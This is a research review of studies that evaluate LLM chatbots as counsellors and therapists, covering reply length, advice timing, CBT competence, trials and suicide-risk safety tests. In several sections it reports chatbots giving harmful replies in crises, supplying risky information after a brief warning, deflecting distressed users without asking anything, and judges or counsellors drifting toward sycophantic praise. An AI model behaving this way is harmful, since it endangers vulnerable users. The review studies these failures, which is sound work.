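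In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling professionals read 18 Japanese counselling sessions about problems at work. Claude 3 Opus played the client, and either GPT-4-turbo or Claude 3 Opus played the counsellor. The professionals rated the client's naturalness at 4.65 out of 10 and described it as compliant, formal and repetitive, with little resistance or ambivalence. The sessions date from April 2024, so newer models may do better.

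The experts also rated how well the counsellor handled arguments against change, a central skill in motivational interviewing. Their agreement was close to zero (0.03 for a single rater, where 1 is perfect). Kiuchi and colleagues point out that a client who seldom argues gives the counsellor few chances to show this skill. A compliant simulated client also makes it hard to judge a chatbot's advice, because even a badly timed suggestion looks successful. Human clients may answer a suggestion with "I've tried that" or stop writing. The simulated client that Baldo and colleagues instructed to doubt every suggestion had the opposite problem, because it was unusually persistent.

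LLM judges may share the simulated client's preferences. Four recent models also rated the Japanese sessions, and they scored overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did on a 5-point scale. The models often praised a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning, while the experts criticised directive counsellors and shallow reflection of feelings. If GPT-5.4 judges the same way, it probably missed some premature problem-solving in the dementia conversations, though it had a more specific definition to work from.

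### Sixty-five students and a chatbot with a timekeeper

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) used people instead of a simulated client. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations, each had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. The researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

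A second language model ran in the background and controlled the pace. It tracked the time and the conversation so far, and prompted the chatbot when to move on. The chatbot first built some rapport, then worked out with the student what the problem was, applied a CBT technique, and ended the session politely. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it had information about how much of the session was left. But because the second model controlled when the exploration ended, the study can't show when a model would start giving advice without that control.

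The average session had 49 messages. If that number includes both sides, the student and the chatbot completed an exchange about every 73 seconds. The counsellors in KokoroChat, the Japanese collection of typed role-plays, took about 100 seconds per exchange in their hour-long sessions. A reply of 313 words, GPT-4.1's average in the dementia conversations, takes more than 73 seconds to read. This chatbot must therefore have written much shorter replies, and it kept a back-and-forth going with the students.

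Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, on which the maximum score is 66 and competent CBT requires at least 40. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. For comparison, Herbener and colleagues combined 18 earlier studies that rated human practitioners on the same scale. The practitioners averaged 40.3, and the chatbot averaged 38.1 after adjustment.

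How the chatbot compares with humans depends on which human studies we use. It did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the humans in all the studies combined. But it did about as well as those in the six best-conducted studies, and about 0.5 standard deviations better than those in five studies of medium quality. Most of its overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies. Six studies are too few to show that the chatbot and humans do equally well.

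The two-point difference is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The human practitioners had treated different clients in different studies, and the scale was designed for recordings, in which a rater can hear tone of voice. The graduate students also knew that they were rating an AI. Even similar scores would not mean that the chatbot was as effective as a therapist, as Herbener told Dolan.

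The chatbot outscored human practitioners on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but did worse on CBT-specific techniques, including identifying the client's key beliefs, guided discovery, and adapting the method to the person. GPT-4 had the same weakness in the sessions that Iftikhar and colleagues replayed, so the problem persists even when the client can respond to the chatbot.

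Guided discovery depends largely on turn-taking, because each question has to build on the client's last answer. A model can ask a question in every turn without leading the client to an insight. The timekeeper may have made this harder, because a client who is two questions away from an insight won't reach it if the session moves on. A human therapist also watches the clock, but can decide to skip the homework.

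In another study, 19 people used a chatbot for cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which clients examine and rework unhelpful thoughts. Four mental-health professionals also reviewed the chatbot. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) concludes that models suit the structured steps of this technique. Tone, the balance of power and the client's engagement over a whole session were harder to reproduce.

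### Side-by-side tests of chatbots and therapists

Two groups have compared chatbots with human therapists directly, using the same kind of typed CBT session for both, and got opposite results. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), Sebastian Acevedo of Emory University and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT, who consistently scored higher. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports on a trial by Limbic, a British company that makes AI for mental health care. In that trial, 227 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression had a session with a language model, with the same model plus Limbic's own software, or with one of six licensed CBT therapists. Clinicians who didn't know the source of the transcripts rated the AI higher than the therapists.

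The differences between the systems could be enough to explain the disagreement. The choice of therapists may matter as much, because one psychiatrist or six therapists can easily be better or worse than average, particularly in text, where they can't use their voices. Limbic also had a commercial interest in the result. Good marks for CBT don't show that a chatbot was as brief as a therapist or gave the client as much room to talk.

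### Clients who pick up the chatbot's language

*AI counsellors exaggerate linguistic qualities of human counsellors* analyses real written conversations in Chinese, whereas all the people in the research described so far were study participants. Hundreds of the clients had human counsellors and thousands had AI ones. The paper compares the language of the two groups and how far clients adapt their language to the counsellor's.

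Human and AI counsellors had much in common. Both tended to write predictable messages and express positive feelings, though the AI did so more. Clients adapted their language more to the AI than to human counsellors, even in ways that the AI's writing differed from a human counsellor's. Researchers had not assigned clients to a human or the AI, so those who talked to the AI may have differed from the start in their problems or how they wrote.

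Therapists normally do much of the adapting. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites early evidence that therapists match their clients' style, and that closer matching goes with less distress after treatment. In the comparison by Kian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 matched its users' style less closely than therapists matched their clients'. Together with the Chinese data, this suggests that clients may do more of the adapting with a chatbot, although the two studies used different languages, models and measures.

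It is unclear whether that is good for clients. Suppose the client with the silent sister writes that she keeps "going over" the last conversation, the chatbot calls this rumination, and two turns later she writes about "my rumination". Her language now matches the chatbot's more closely, but a measure of similarity can't show whether she has learned a useful concept, which is one aim of CBT, or dropped her own description before anyone asked what she was going over.

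Outside counselling, how closely each turn aligns with the last is linked partly to how the AI writes. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares conversations between people with conversations between people and AI. In both, language that organises the conversation went with less alignment, and giving the other party room to shape the conversation went with more. The link with organising language was nearly four times as strong with an AI. The alignment of one turn also predicted that of the next about nine times as strongly with an AI as between people, so conversations with an AI tended to stay as they had begun. These are correlations from conversations that were not counselling, but if the same holds there, a chatbot that opens with a structured list may set the pattern for the rest of the conversation.

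A small experiment suggests that a chatbot's role affects both language style matching and how users rate the chatbot. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a pilot trial with Afghan women, in which some participants talked to standard GPT-4 and others to a chatbot set up as a supportive listener. Across the 40 women in these two groups, language style matching was about 0.7 standard deviations higher with the supportive listener. The women also rated that chatbot higher for comfort, encouragement and praise, but not for how well it understood them. Style matching is a symmetrical measure, so it can't show whether the chatbot adapted to the women or the women to the chatbot.

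## Whether shorter turns and later advice help clients

So far, human counsellors have been the standard for judging chatbots. A chatbot that writes 300 words at a time or gives advice in its first reply does badly by that standard, because therapists rarely do either. But therapists may keep their turns short and hold back advice more because they were trained to than because of evidence that clients get better faster that way. People may also want something different from a chatbot at midnight than from a weekly appointment.

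To find out whether shorter turns and later advice help clients, we would need to know how clients are doing weeks later and whether the helper's turn-taking affected that. Most of the research measures immediate responses, such as what the client says next or how they rate the conversation.

### What clients say after a question

Clients may open up more if therapists ask questions and reflect before advising. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 119,233 transcribed client turns from 1,573 one-to-one therapy sessions. Language models scored each therapist turn for empathy (warmth, reflection and understanding of the client's experience) and exploration (questions and probes), and scored how personal the client's next turn was.

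Clients disclosed slightly more after therapist turns with more empathy or more exploration. When the therapist's score on either measure was one standard deviation higher, the client's disclosure was 0.086 standard deviations higher on average. Each association accounts for less than 1% of the variation in disclosure. Chen and colleagues stress how small the associations are, and suggest that empathy over a longer stretch may matter more than empathy in a single turn. That is plausible, since a session averaged about 150 turns.

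Even this small association may not be causal. A client who is already opening up gives the therapist more to empathise with, and will probably carry on opening up anyway. The statistical model adjusted for the therapist's last turn, the rapport in the previous session and the number of sessions so far, but not for what the client had just said. A question like "What happened the last time you two spoke?" is hard to answer without saying something personal, so some of the association between questions and exploration is just clients answering what they were asked. All the sessions also came from only 37 clients.

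More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean the client is getting better, either. After empathic turns, clients expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression (a coefficient of 0.118) and slightly less enjoyment (−0.037). Many therapists would welcome this because they think clients have to face painful feelings before they can deal with them. The study did not track clients' symptoms, so it can't show whether those therapists are right. It gives some support to asking and reflecting, but it did not measure advice or turn length, so it provides no evidence on how long to hold advice back.

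### Better-rated sessions had more suggestions

Inaba's analysis of KokoroChat, the Japanese collection of 6,589 typed role-plays, covers advice. Counsellors played the clients and rated the sessions, and the analysis compares the highest-rated third with the lowest-rated third.

Questions made up 29% of counsellors' messages in the top third of sessions and 37% in the bottom third. Inaba suggests that counsellors in the poorer sessions may have relied on gathering information at the expense of empathy. Dividing the published counts by the number of sessions gives a different impression.

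| Counsellor messages per session | Top-rated third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Reflections of feeling | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Affirmations | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Suggestions | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Counsellors in the bottom third asked no more questions than those in the top third, but they wrote less of everything else, so questions made up a larger share of what the client read. Fifteen questions in an hour may be fine if the counsellor responds to the client's answers between them. That would also fit the results of Chen and colleagues, where a single question tended to bring out a little more from the client. The constant questioning that Baldo and colleagues saw in their 2026 models then looks more concerning, because those questions mostly replaced reflections.

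The better sessions also had more suggestions, which counts against the idea that good counsellors hold back advice. The raters were counsellors themselves and would presumably have noticed advice that came too early. Still, four suggestions in about 53 messages is a much lower rate than that of the 2024 chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested, which made a suggestion in about two out of three replies. The counts also cover the whole hour, so all four suggestions could have come in the last ten minutes.

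Inaba also measured quality by the change in the client's distress between the first and second halves of the session, as scored by a language model. Distress fell more in sessions with a larger share of affirmations (a correlation of 0.20) or suggestions (0.13). It fell less in sessions with a larger share of questions, particularly closed ones (0.13). The share of reflections was almost unrelated to the change in distress. When Inaba adjusted for the client's distress in the first half, distress fell slightly less in sessions with a larger share of reflections (0.075).

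These correlations are weak, and the cause could run the other way. If a client calms down after half an hour, the counsellor can start suggesting what to do next, so the improvement leads to the suggestions. Inaba tested this explanation for affirmations. Affirmations early in the session also correlated with a larger fall in distress (0.10), and counsellors were slightly more likely to affirm clients who were more distressed at that moment. So counsellors were not simply affirming clients who already felt better. But skilled counsellors may both affirm more and do other things well, which could explain the correlation. The reported checks also do not settle whether suggestions cause improvement or follow it.

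In this study, an affirmation is a positive remark about the client's strengths, efforts or actions. Sympathy alone doesn't count. A counsellor might tell the client with the silent sister, "You've kept trying to reach her, even though it hurts each time." The chatbots in the Scholich study affirmed clients more than the therapists did, and we have no reason from this evidence to count that against them. But a chatbot can also tell every user that they are strong and brave, and Inaba warns that such indiscriminate praise risks becoming sycophancy. The labels did not separate generic praise from praise for something the client had done.

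### Caregivers who wanted advice sooner

Unlike counsellors who play clients, ordinary chatbot users often don't know how a session is supposed to go, and some find the exploring tedious. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of a chatbot with people who look after a relative. Problem-solving therapy breaks a practical difficulty into steps and works out what to do about each. The 28 caregivers analysed chatted with every version in random order, for about five minutes and at least eight turns. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot's empathy and answered four questions about the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond with the helper and agreement on goals and tasks.

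Two of the versions had instructions to trace the chain of events, thoughts and feelings behind a problem before offering help. Some caregivers liked this, and one wrote that the questions helped them find the roots of their guilt and anxiety. Other caregivers reached the end of their eight turns without the suggestions they had hoped for. Some said they would rather get advice directly than have the chatbot ask which strategies they had already tried.

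That last complaint is about guided discovery, which is more work for the client than reading advice. A caregiver with ten minutes to spare may reasonably want a list. The study may understate how many people feel this way, because the researchers excluded five participants for not following instructions, for example by repeatedly asking for resources without first describing a problem. But eight turns is a very short conversation. A human therapist might not have given any advice by then either, and a client who expected a second session would probably mind less.

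The four versions averaged from 67 to 133 words per turn. Words per turn had no significant correlation with empathy or alliance. The correlation with the total empathy score was 0.17 (p = 0.075), with longer replies scoring slightly higher. The published figures imply about 110 ratings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.35, although the true interval is probably a little different because each caregiver gave four ratings. Longer replies could therefore have made no difference or helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have made the chatbot seem much less empathic.

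This result applies only to the range of reply lengths the researchers tested. Even the shortest version wrote almost twice as much per turn as the therapists in the Scholich study, and the longest wrote less than half as much as GPT-4.1 did in the dementia conversations. The versions also differed in more than length. The one with the longest replies ran on Llama 3, while the others ran on GPT-4o, and each had its own prompt.

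Wang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could explain why it is asking so many questions, or let users choose between a fuller assessment and quicker advice. A human counsellor can do much the same by asking, "Would it help to think this through first, or are you looking for ideas?" The question takes one short turn, and the client's answer is a better guide to when to give advice than a general rule.

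### People who chose the AI

Clients' expectations affect more than the timing of advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices. Each participant chatted by text for five minutes, knowing whether their partner was an AI or a person. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

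People who had chosen the AI and got it found the conversation more empathic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. They were also more satisfied and had a stronger wish to continue. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but their other ratings were no higher.

The AI's replies do not seem to explain this difference in ratings, since an LLM judge found them equally empathic whether or not the participant had asked for an AI. Much of the difference therefore came from the people reading the replies. Readers in single-reply studies often preferred the longer answers that models wrote, but these experiments suggest that such a preference may depend on the reader as well as the text. A list of five tips may please someone who opened a chatbot for quick, private advice, but it could disappoint someone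 who is using one only because the wait for a therapist is four months.

Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI or human partner, but could not randomise which one they preferred. People who chose the AI already thought it less judgmental and better at giving advice than a human stranger, so we can't tell whether choosing it made them like it more. The human partners were untrained strangers, given the same brief instruction as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. A trained counsellor might have done better with both groups. The researchers did not vary the length of replies or the timing of advice.

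After the conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. These results are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that the users felt better at the end of the month than they would have otherwise.

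### What makes clients suspect a machine

Turn-taking could also affect whether clients believe they are writing to a person. Two studies of the same crisis helpline in India, where people write to counsellors on WhatsApp, are relevant here. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, searched 75,777 conversations from May 2024 to March 2025, when the counsellors had no official AI assistance. In 1,157 of them (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

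A language model then looked for anything the counsellor had done that might have prompted the suspicion.

| Possible trigger | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| No clear trigger | 46.6% |
| Not answering the client's questions | 17.9% |
| Repetitive or formulaic replies | 14.6% |
| Impersonal replies | 12.5% |
| Long delays | 8.5% |

One client asked whether they were talking to a bot because the counsellor kept repeating the same question without offering a solution. A counsellor who answers every request for help with another question may be following the textbook, but can sound scripted to the client. Some of these clients probably did receive scripted messages, because counsellors had to ask standard intake and safety questions, and many conversations opened with automated messages.

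The table lists long delays but not instant replies. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless, because the coding scheme had no category for fast replies. The trigger labels are also the least reliable part of the study. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed poorly on them (0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect), and the model's labels agreed with human labels only slightly better (0.44).

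The idea that fast replies make clients suspect a machine comes from the counsellors. In March 2025, the helpline gave them an AI "copilot" that drafts a reply on request, which the counsellor can send, edit or discard. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 counsellors and surveyed 56 for *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*. Some thought that immediate replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing made clients suspicious. About 16% of those surveyed mentioned clients who had asked whether they were an AI, and counsellors described using the copilot less after this happened. Nobody tested the idea experimentally, for example by delaying half of the drafts by a minute.

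The counsellors' edits to the drafts are more informative. They substantially edited 27,778 drafts, removing a question from 55% of these and an expression of empathy from 33.5%, and adding empathy to only 7.5%. For example, one draft acknowledged the loneliness of a client who was single and about to move, but the counsellor deleted the question that followed, about whether anything else about the situation had been difficult. The researchers also watched counsellors at work, and some often removed or softened early questions so that the client could direct the conversation.

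Counsellors also complained that the copilot offered solutions too quickly. One said it jumped to coping mechanisms "way too soon", and another said it left too little space for the client to open up. The copilot therefore asked too many questions and gave advice too early, two faults that earlier comparisons had found in separate models. But almost all the counsellors in the survey found it helpful, and some valued its questions.

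These edits show how practising counsellors think a reply to a real client should look. Pham and colleagues did not measure client outcomes, so the edits don't show that clients did better with the edited version. A counsellor may also delete a question simply because the client has already answered it.

### Trials of whole chatbots

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot improves people's symptoms. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses a generative language model. Therabot's developers put more than 100,000 hours of human work into it and trained the model on dialogues curated by experts, according to The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental-health research. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an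 eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with a daily reminder to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

In all three groups, symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Users rated the therapeutic alliance about as highly as clients in outpatient therapy do. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reports that users' trust in Therabot was comparable to trust in a mental-health professional. Users sent an average of 260 messages each over about six hours, or one every 86 seconds, which is close to the pace of typed counselling between people.

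The result is good evidence that people did better with Therabot than with nothing, but it doesn't show which part of Therabot helped. Users got daily reminders, CBT techniques, something to turn to at any hour, and a certain style of conversation. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. A comparison with a waiting list can't show whether users would have improved more or less if Therabot's replies had been twice as long.

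ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a tougher test, which compared AI with another treatment. In this 12-week trial among university students with psychological distress, those who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy. The result is striking, but it is weak evidence about turn-taking because members of a therapy group share the floor with everyone else in the room, while a chatbot's user gets every second turn. The treatments also differ in privacy, convenience and whether participants must attend at a set time.

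Across trials, the benefits look modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations relative to control groups. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed a difference of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results for depression varied more than chance would explain, so some products or comparisons did much better or worse than the average.

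Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies directly compare the two types. Such comparisons might help show the effect of conversational style, because rule-based chatbots choose their replies from a script and their developers can keep every turn as short as they like. Comparisons across separate trials, however, mix the effect of the technology with differences in structure, frequency of use and length of treatment.

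The most revealing comparison may be between a chatbot and written material. In a trial from Limbic, 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression got either the company's generative AI app or CBT workbooks as PDF files. A workbook is an extreme case of one-sided talk, since it consists of teaching and advice with no replies from the reader. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports that people used the app 2.4 times as much as the workbooks and spent 3.8 times as long with it. Over six weeks, though, Limbic describes the app as only "as safe and effective as" the workbooks.

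If conversation itself helped a lot, we would expect people who got much more of it to improve more. Perhaps the CBT material accounted for most of the benefit in both groups. Perhaps six weeks was too short, or the app's conversations weren't good enough to add anything. The trial is a reason not to treat engagement as a stand-in for benefit, especially for a company that wants its users to stay engaged, but it doesn't show that turn-taking is unimportant.

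### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use one model and change only one feature. Half of the users could get replies of at most 40 words, and the other half replies of any length. In a second experiment, one version of the chatbot could wait to make suggestions until the user had described the problem or asked for ideas, while an otherwise identical version could advise at once. The researchers would compare symptoms weeks later and count how many people had stopped using each version. None of the trials described above did this.

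Limbic's other trial, which compared AI with licensed therapists, came closest to testing whether turn-taking helps clients. It ran one language model with and without the company's own software. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) call this software a cognitive layer in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. Because the model was the same, any difference must come from the layer. But the layer is a whole system for clinical reasoning, so the trial can't isolate the effect of turn-taking. The trial also measured how competent the CBT looked to clinicians after one session, not whether clients recovered.

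In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) set out to measure depression, anxiety and well-being. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Solution-focused therapy is an established human therapy that spends little time exploring the problem. The therapist soon asks what the client wants to be different and what has already worked, so that the client supplies the solutions. A chatbot that copied this approach would move to solutions too early by the standards of Hill's three stages, but not by those of solution-focused therapy. The two chatbots in this trial differ in too many ways for a difference in their results to show the effect of discussing solutions early.

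A direct test would also have to be large. If shorter replies improved depression by 0.2 standard deviations (half the average benefit of a whole chatbot in the meta-analysis), researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is almost four times as many as in the Therabot trial. A trial of the usual size could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

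## Suicide risk, strained conversations and advice given too soon

For most clients, a badly timed suggestion wastes a few minutes, but it matters more when the client is in danger and the helper doesn't know it yet. Suppose the client with the silent sister has also begun to think her family would be better off without her. She might well leave that out of her first message, and a chatbot that answers with tips for sleep and concentration gives her little reason to mention it. A counsellor who asked what goes through her mind at night might hear about it a turn or two later.

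Turn-taking could affect safety in at least three ways, and the evidence for them differs in strength:

- Advice without inquiry can miss facts that change what is safe to suggest. Tests with scripted clients support this, though only indirectly.
- Judging the risk of suicide takes short, direct questions about intent, plan and means. Clinicians broadly agree on this, but the research on chatbots doesn't show whether such questions prevent harm when a chatbot asks them.
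- A person in acute distress may not take in a long reply. This is plausible, but it rests on clinicians' opinions and on reasoning that nobody has tested with chatbot users.

### Chatbots that turned tentative

Scholich and colleagues' second fictional client eventually discloses suicidal thoughts. Therapists said that at such a moment they stop leaving decisions to the client and start giving instructions. The chatbots had given plenty of instructions about everyday problems but became less directive here. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika told the client that there were many reasons to stick around.

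One therapist objected when Replika invited the client to contact a hotline. She would have told the client to go to the emergency room or asked for permission to call 911. Pi let the client go, but another therapist said that a client's promise to go to the emergency room isn't enough, and that a therapist would help make the call and stay on the phone until the client had reached someone.

Only three of the seven chatbots gave a phone number. Gemini had mentioned the US suicide hotline before the client brought up suicide. It answered the disclosure with a short message urging the client to call 988, and repeated this in its next two replies. Claude and the Character.ai chatbot gave a number only in their second reply after the disclosure. Therapists ranked ChatGPT first in this scenario even though it gave no number, but they were comparing it only with Pi and Replika, which gave none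 either.

These chatbots are now old, but the scenario shows why "give less advice" is a poor general rule. A developer who had read only the therapists' complaints about the family quarrel might instruct a chatbot to hold back suggestions and let clients find their own answers. With a suicidal client, that instruction would make the chatbot even more tentative when therapists want it to be firm.

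How much advice to give depends on what the helper knows and how urgent the danger is. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models in suicide-risk conversations and scores them on this basis. Each scripted client sends five messages that reveal progressively more. Raters look for direct questions about safety after the third and fourth messages, when the danger is still partly unclear. After the fifth, which signals acute risk, the model has to direct the client to immediate help, whether or not it asks anything else.

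### Asking about intent, plan and means

The therapists also found no real assessment of risk in the chatbots' replies. In a basic assessment, a therapist asks whether the client intends to act, has a plan, and has the means to carry it out. One therapist described these questions as "very blunt". She would also ask how often the suicidal thoughts come and whether the client has anyone to talk to. Another therapist would ask about past attempts.

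These are inquiries, but unlike the open questions that counsellors usually prefer, many need only a yes or a no. The helper's next step also depends on the answer, so there is good reason to ask them in short turns. If a chatbot puts "Do you have a plan?" in the middle of 300 words of sympathy and coping tips, the client can easily respond to one of the tips instead, and the chatbot won't know whether the client meant no.

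The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of safety. The 2026 models that Baldo and colleagues tested asked questions in most of their turns when they continued real sessions. But a model can ask about the history of a divorce for 20 turns without finding out whether the client is safe.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) illustrates how much an assessment covers. The researchers reviewed 15 existing tools, including the widely used Columbia scale for rating suicide risk, and wrote 11 questions about suicidality and 11 about self-harm. The questions cover whether the person has harmful thoughts, how frequent, intense and long-lasting they are, what triggers them, past attempts, and what protects the person. The researchers then prompted a chatbot to follow the questions as a fixed protocol. Developers can do the same instead of relying on a general-purpose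 model to produce the right question at the right moment.

However, a fixed protocol can reduce trust. On the Indian crisis helpline, formulaic messages were one reason clients suspected they were talking to a machine. A chatbot might lose less trust if it explained why it was asking its questions, but that is a guess.

### Long replies in a crisis

Two therapists in the Scholich study shared the concern of Fonseca and colleagues that people under acute stress can't take in long replies. One said that in person she can see how anxious a client is, and that she would not give an anxious client "all this information". The other, reading ChatGPT's reply to the suicidal client, wanted the instruction to call 911 to come in the first sentence, because someone under high stress won't read all the text.

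The second therapist's point is partly about where the phone number appears in the reply. A 300-word reply that opens with the number may be safer than a 100-word reply that ends with it, because someone who stops reading after two lines will still have seen the number. Gemini's message about 988 was short and gave the number early.

Both therapists were imagining a client, so their remarks don't show how people in distress read chatbot replies. Researchers could test the idea without recruiting people in crisis. For instance, volunteers under mild, harmless stress could read a long or a short reply and then describe its instructions.

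### Newer models and single messages

In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on a much larger scale. They drew 2,044 messages from 12 public collections of mental-health conversations and sorted them by type of crisis. Each model answered every message three times, without any instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience of mental illness helped write.

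| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates of harmful replies understate the risk in a crisis, because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. On messages about suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-nano gave harmful replies 0.35% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 6.40%. Many of Grok's worst replies began with a brief warning and then supplied what the user had asked for.

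A reply can be brief and free of advice and still be poor. GPT-4o-mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry they felt this way but couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a mental-health professional. The judge typically gave such replies a 3. These replies avoid advising too soon, but they also end the conversation without asking anything. GPT-5-nano scored far better. It more often said it was glad the person had reached out, then gave helplines by region and simple techniques for calming down.

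All five models had trouble with messages that only hint at danger. In one, a user asks whether it is possible to hurt oneself without feeling pain. GPT-4o-mini treats this as a factual question, answers with a numbered list of explanations, and recommends medical attention for any injury. It doesn't ask whether the user is thinking of self-harm, which would have helped to distinguish someone at risk from a biology student. This is the study's clearest example of a model giving information before checking whether it is safe to do so.

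The scores are less certain than the number of replies suggests. The judge came within one point of two human raters 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the raters themselves. The judge was also one of the five models tested, although it gave its own replies the lowest average score. It may also score long answers higher, as model judges usually do. DeepSeek's replies, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe as formal, emotionally muted and often lengthy, scored almost as high as GPT-5-nano's. A high score therefore doesn't show that a person in crisis could have used the reply.

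### When the danger emerges over several turns

People rarely disclose suicidal thoughts in one complete message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on chatbot safety, points out that risk seldom appears at a single tipping point and can build over days or weeks of chatting. A client may first mention insomnia, later mention feeling like a burden, and say something that sounds like a farewell only after several exchanges.

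Liu and colleagues tested how the form of a conversation affects a model's response. In July and August 2026, they used the consumer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Eight scripted clients became increasingly suicidal over five messages, four of them openly and four through hints and contradictions. Four other clients were severely distressed but not suicidal, to test whether the chatbots raised needless alarm.

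The study tested each model with each client in three formats. The model received each message alone in a new chat, all the messages so far in one prompt, or the messages one at a time in a continuous conversation. Two raters with mental-health training judged whether the model had directed the client to suitable help by the latest point that three experts considered acceptable, and had made no major safety error.

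| Format | Timely, appropriate intervention |
|---|---|
| Each message alone | 10 of 24 |
| All messages so far in one prompt | 21 of 24 |
| Continuous conversation | 12 of 24 |

The first two rows are relevant to giving advice without asking questions first. The client and the danger are the same in both, but a model given the earlier facts responds safely about twice as often. A chatbot that never asks about those facts is in much the same position as one that is given each message alone. But the combined prompt also told the model to consider everything the user had said, which may account for some of the improvement.

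More worryingly, the models did little better in a continuous conversation than with isolated messages. By the fifth turn they had all the facts in the combined prompt, yet they intervened in time only half as often as a perfect system would. Perhaps a model that has been offering everyday support for three turns tends to carry on in that role. But the combined prompt differed from the conversation in several ways, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't attribute the gap to the model's own earlier replies. The gap was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT, but with only eight suicidal clients, differences between products are uncertain.

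When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues prepared their collection, they joined the user's side of longer conversations into one message. The models in Liu and colleagues' study did best with a similar format, so the low rates of harmful replies in the single-message tests may underestimate how often models reply harmfully in conversations that unfold turn by turn.

For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 960 longer conversations with deployed chatbots, each lasting 20 turns. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six clients, from teenagers to an elderly person, who had either suicidal thoughts without a plan or an explicit suicide plan. GPT-5.4 flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as playing down the risk or agreeing with hopeless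 beliefs.

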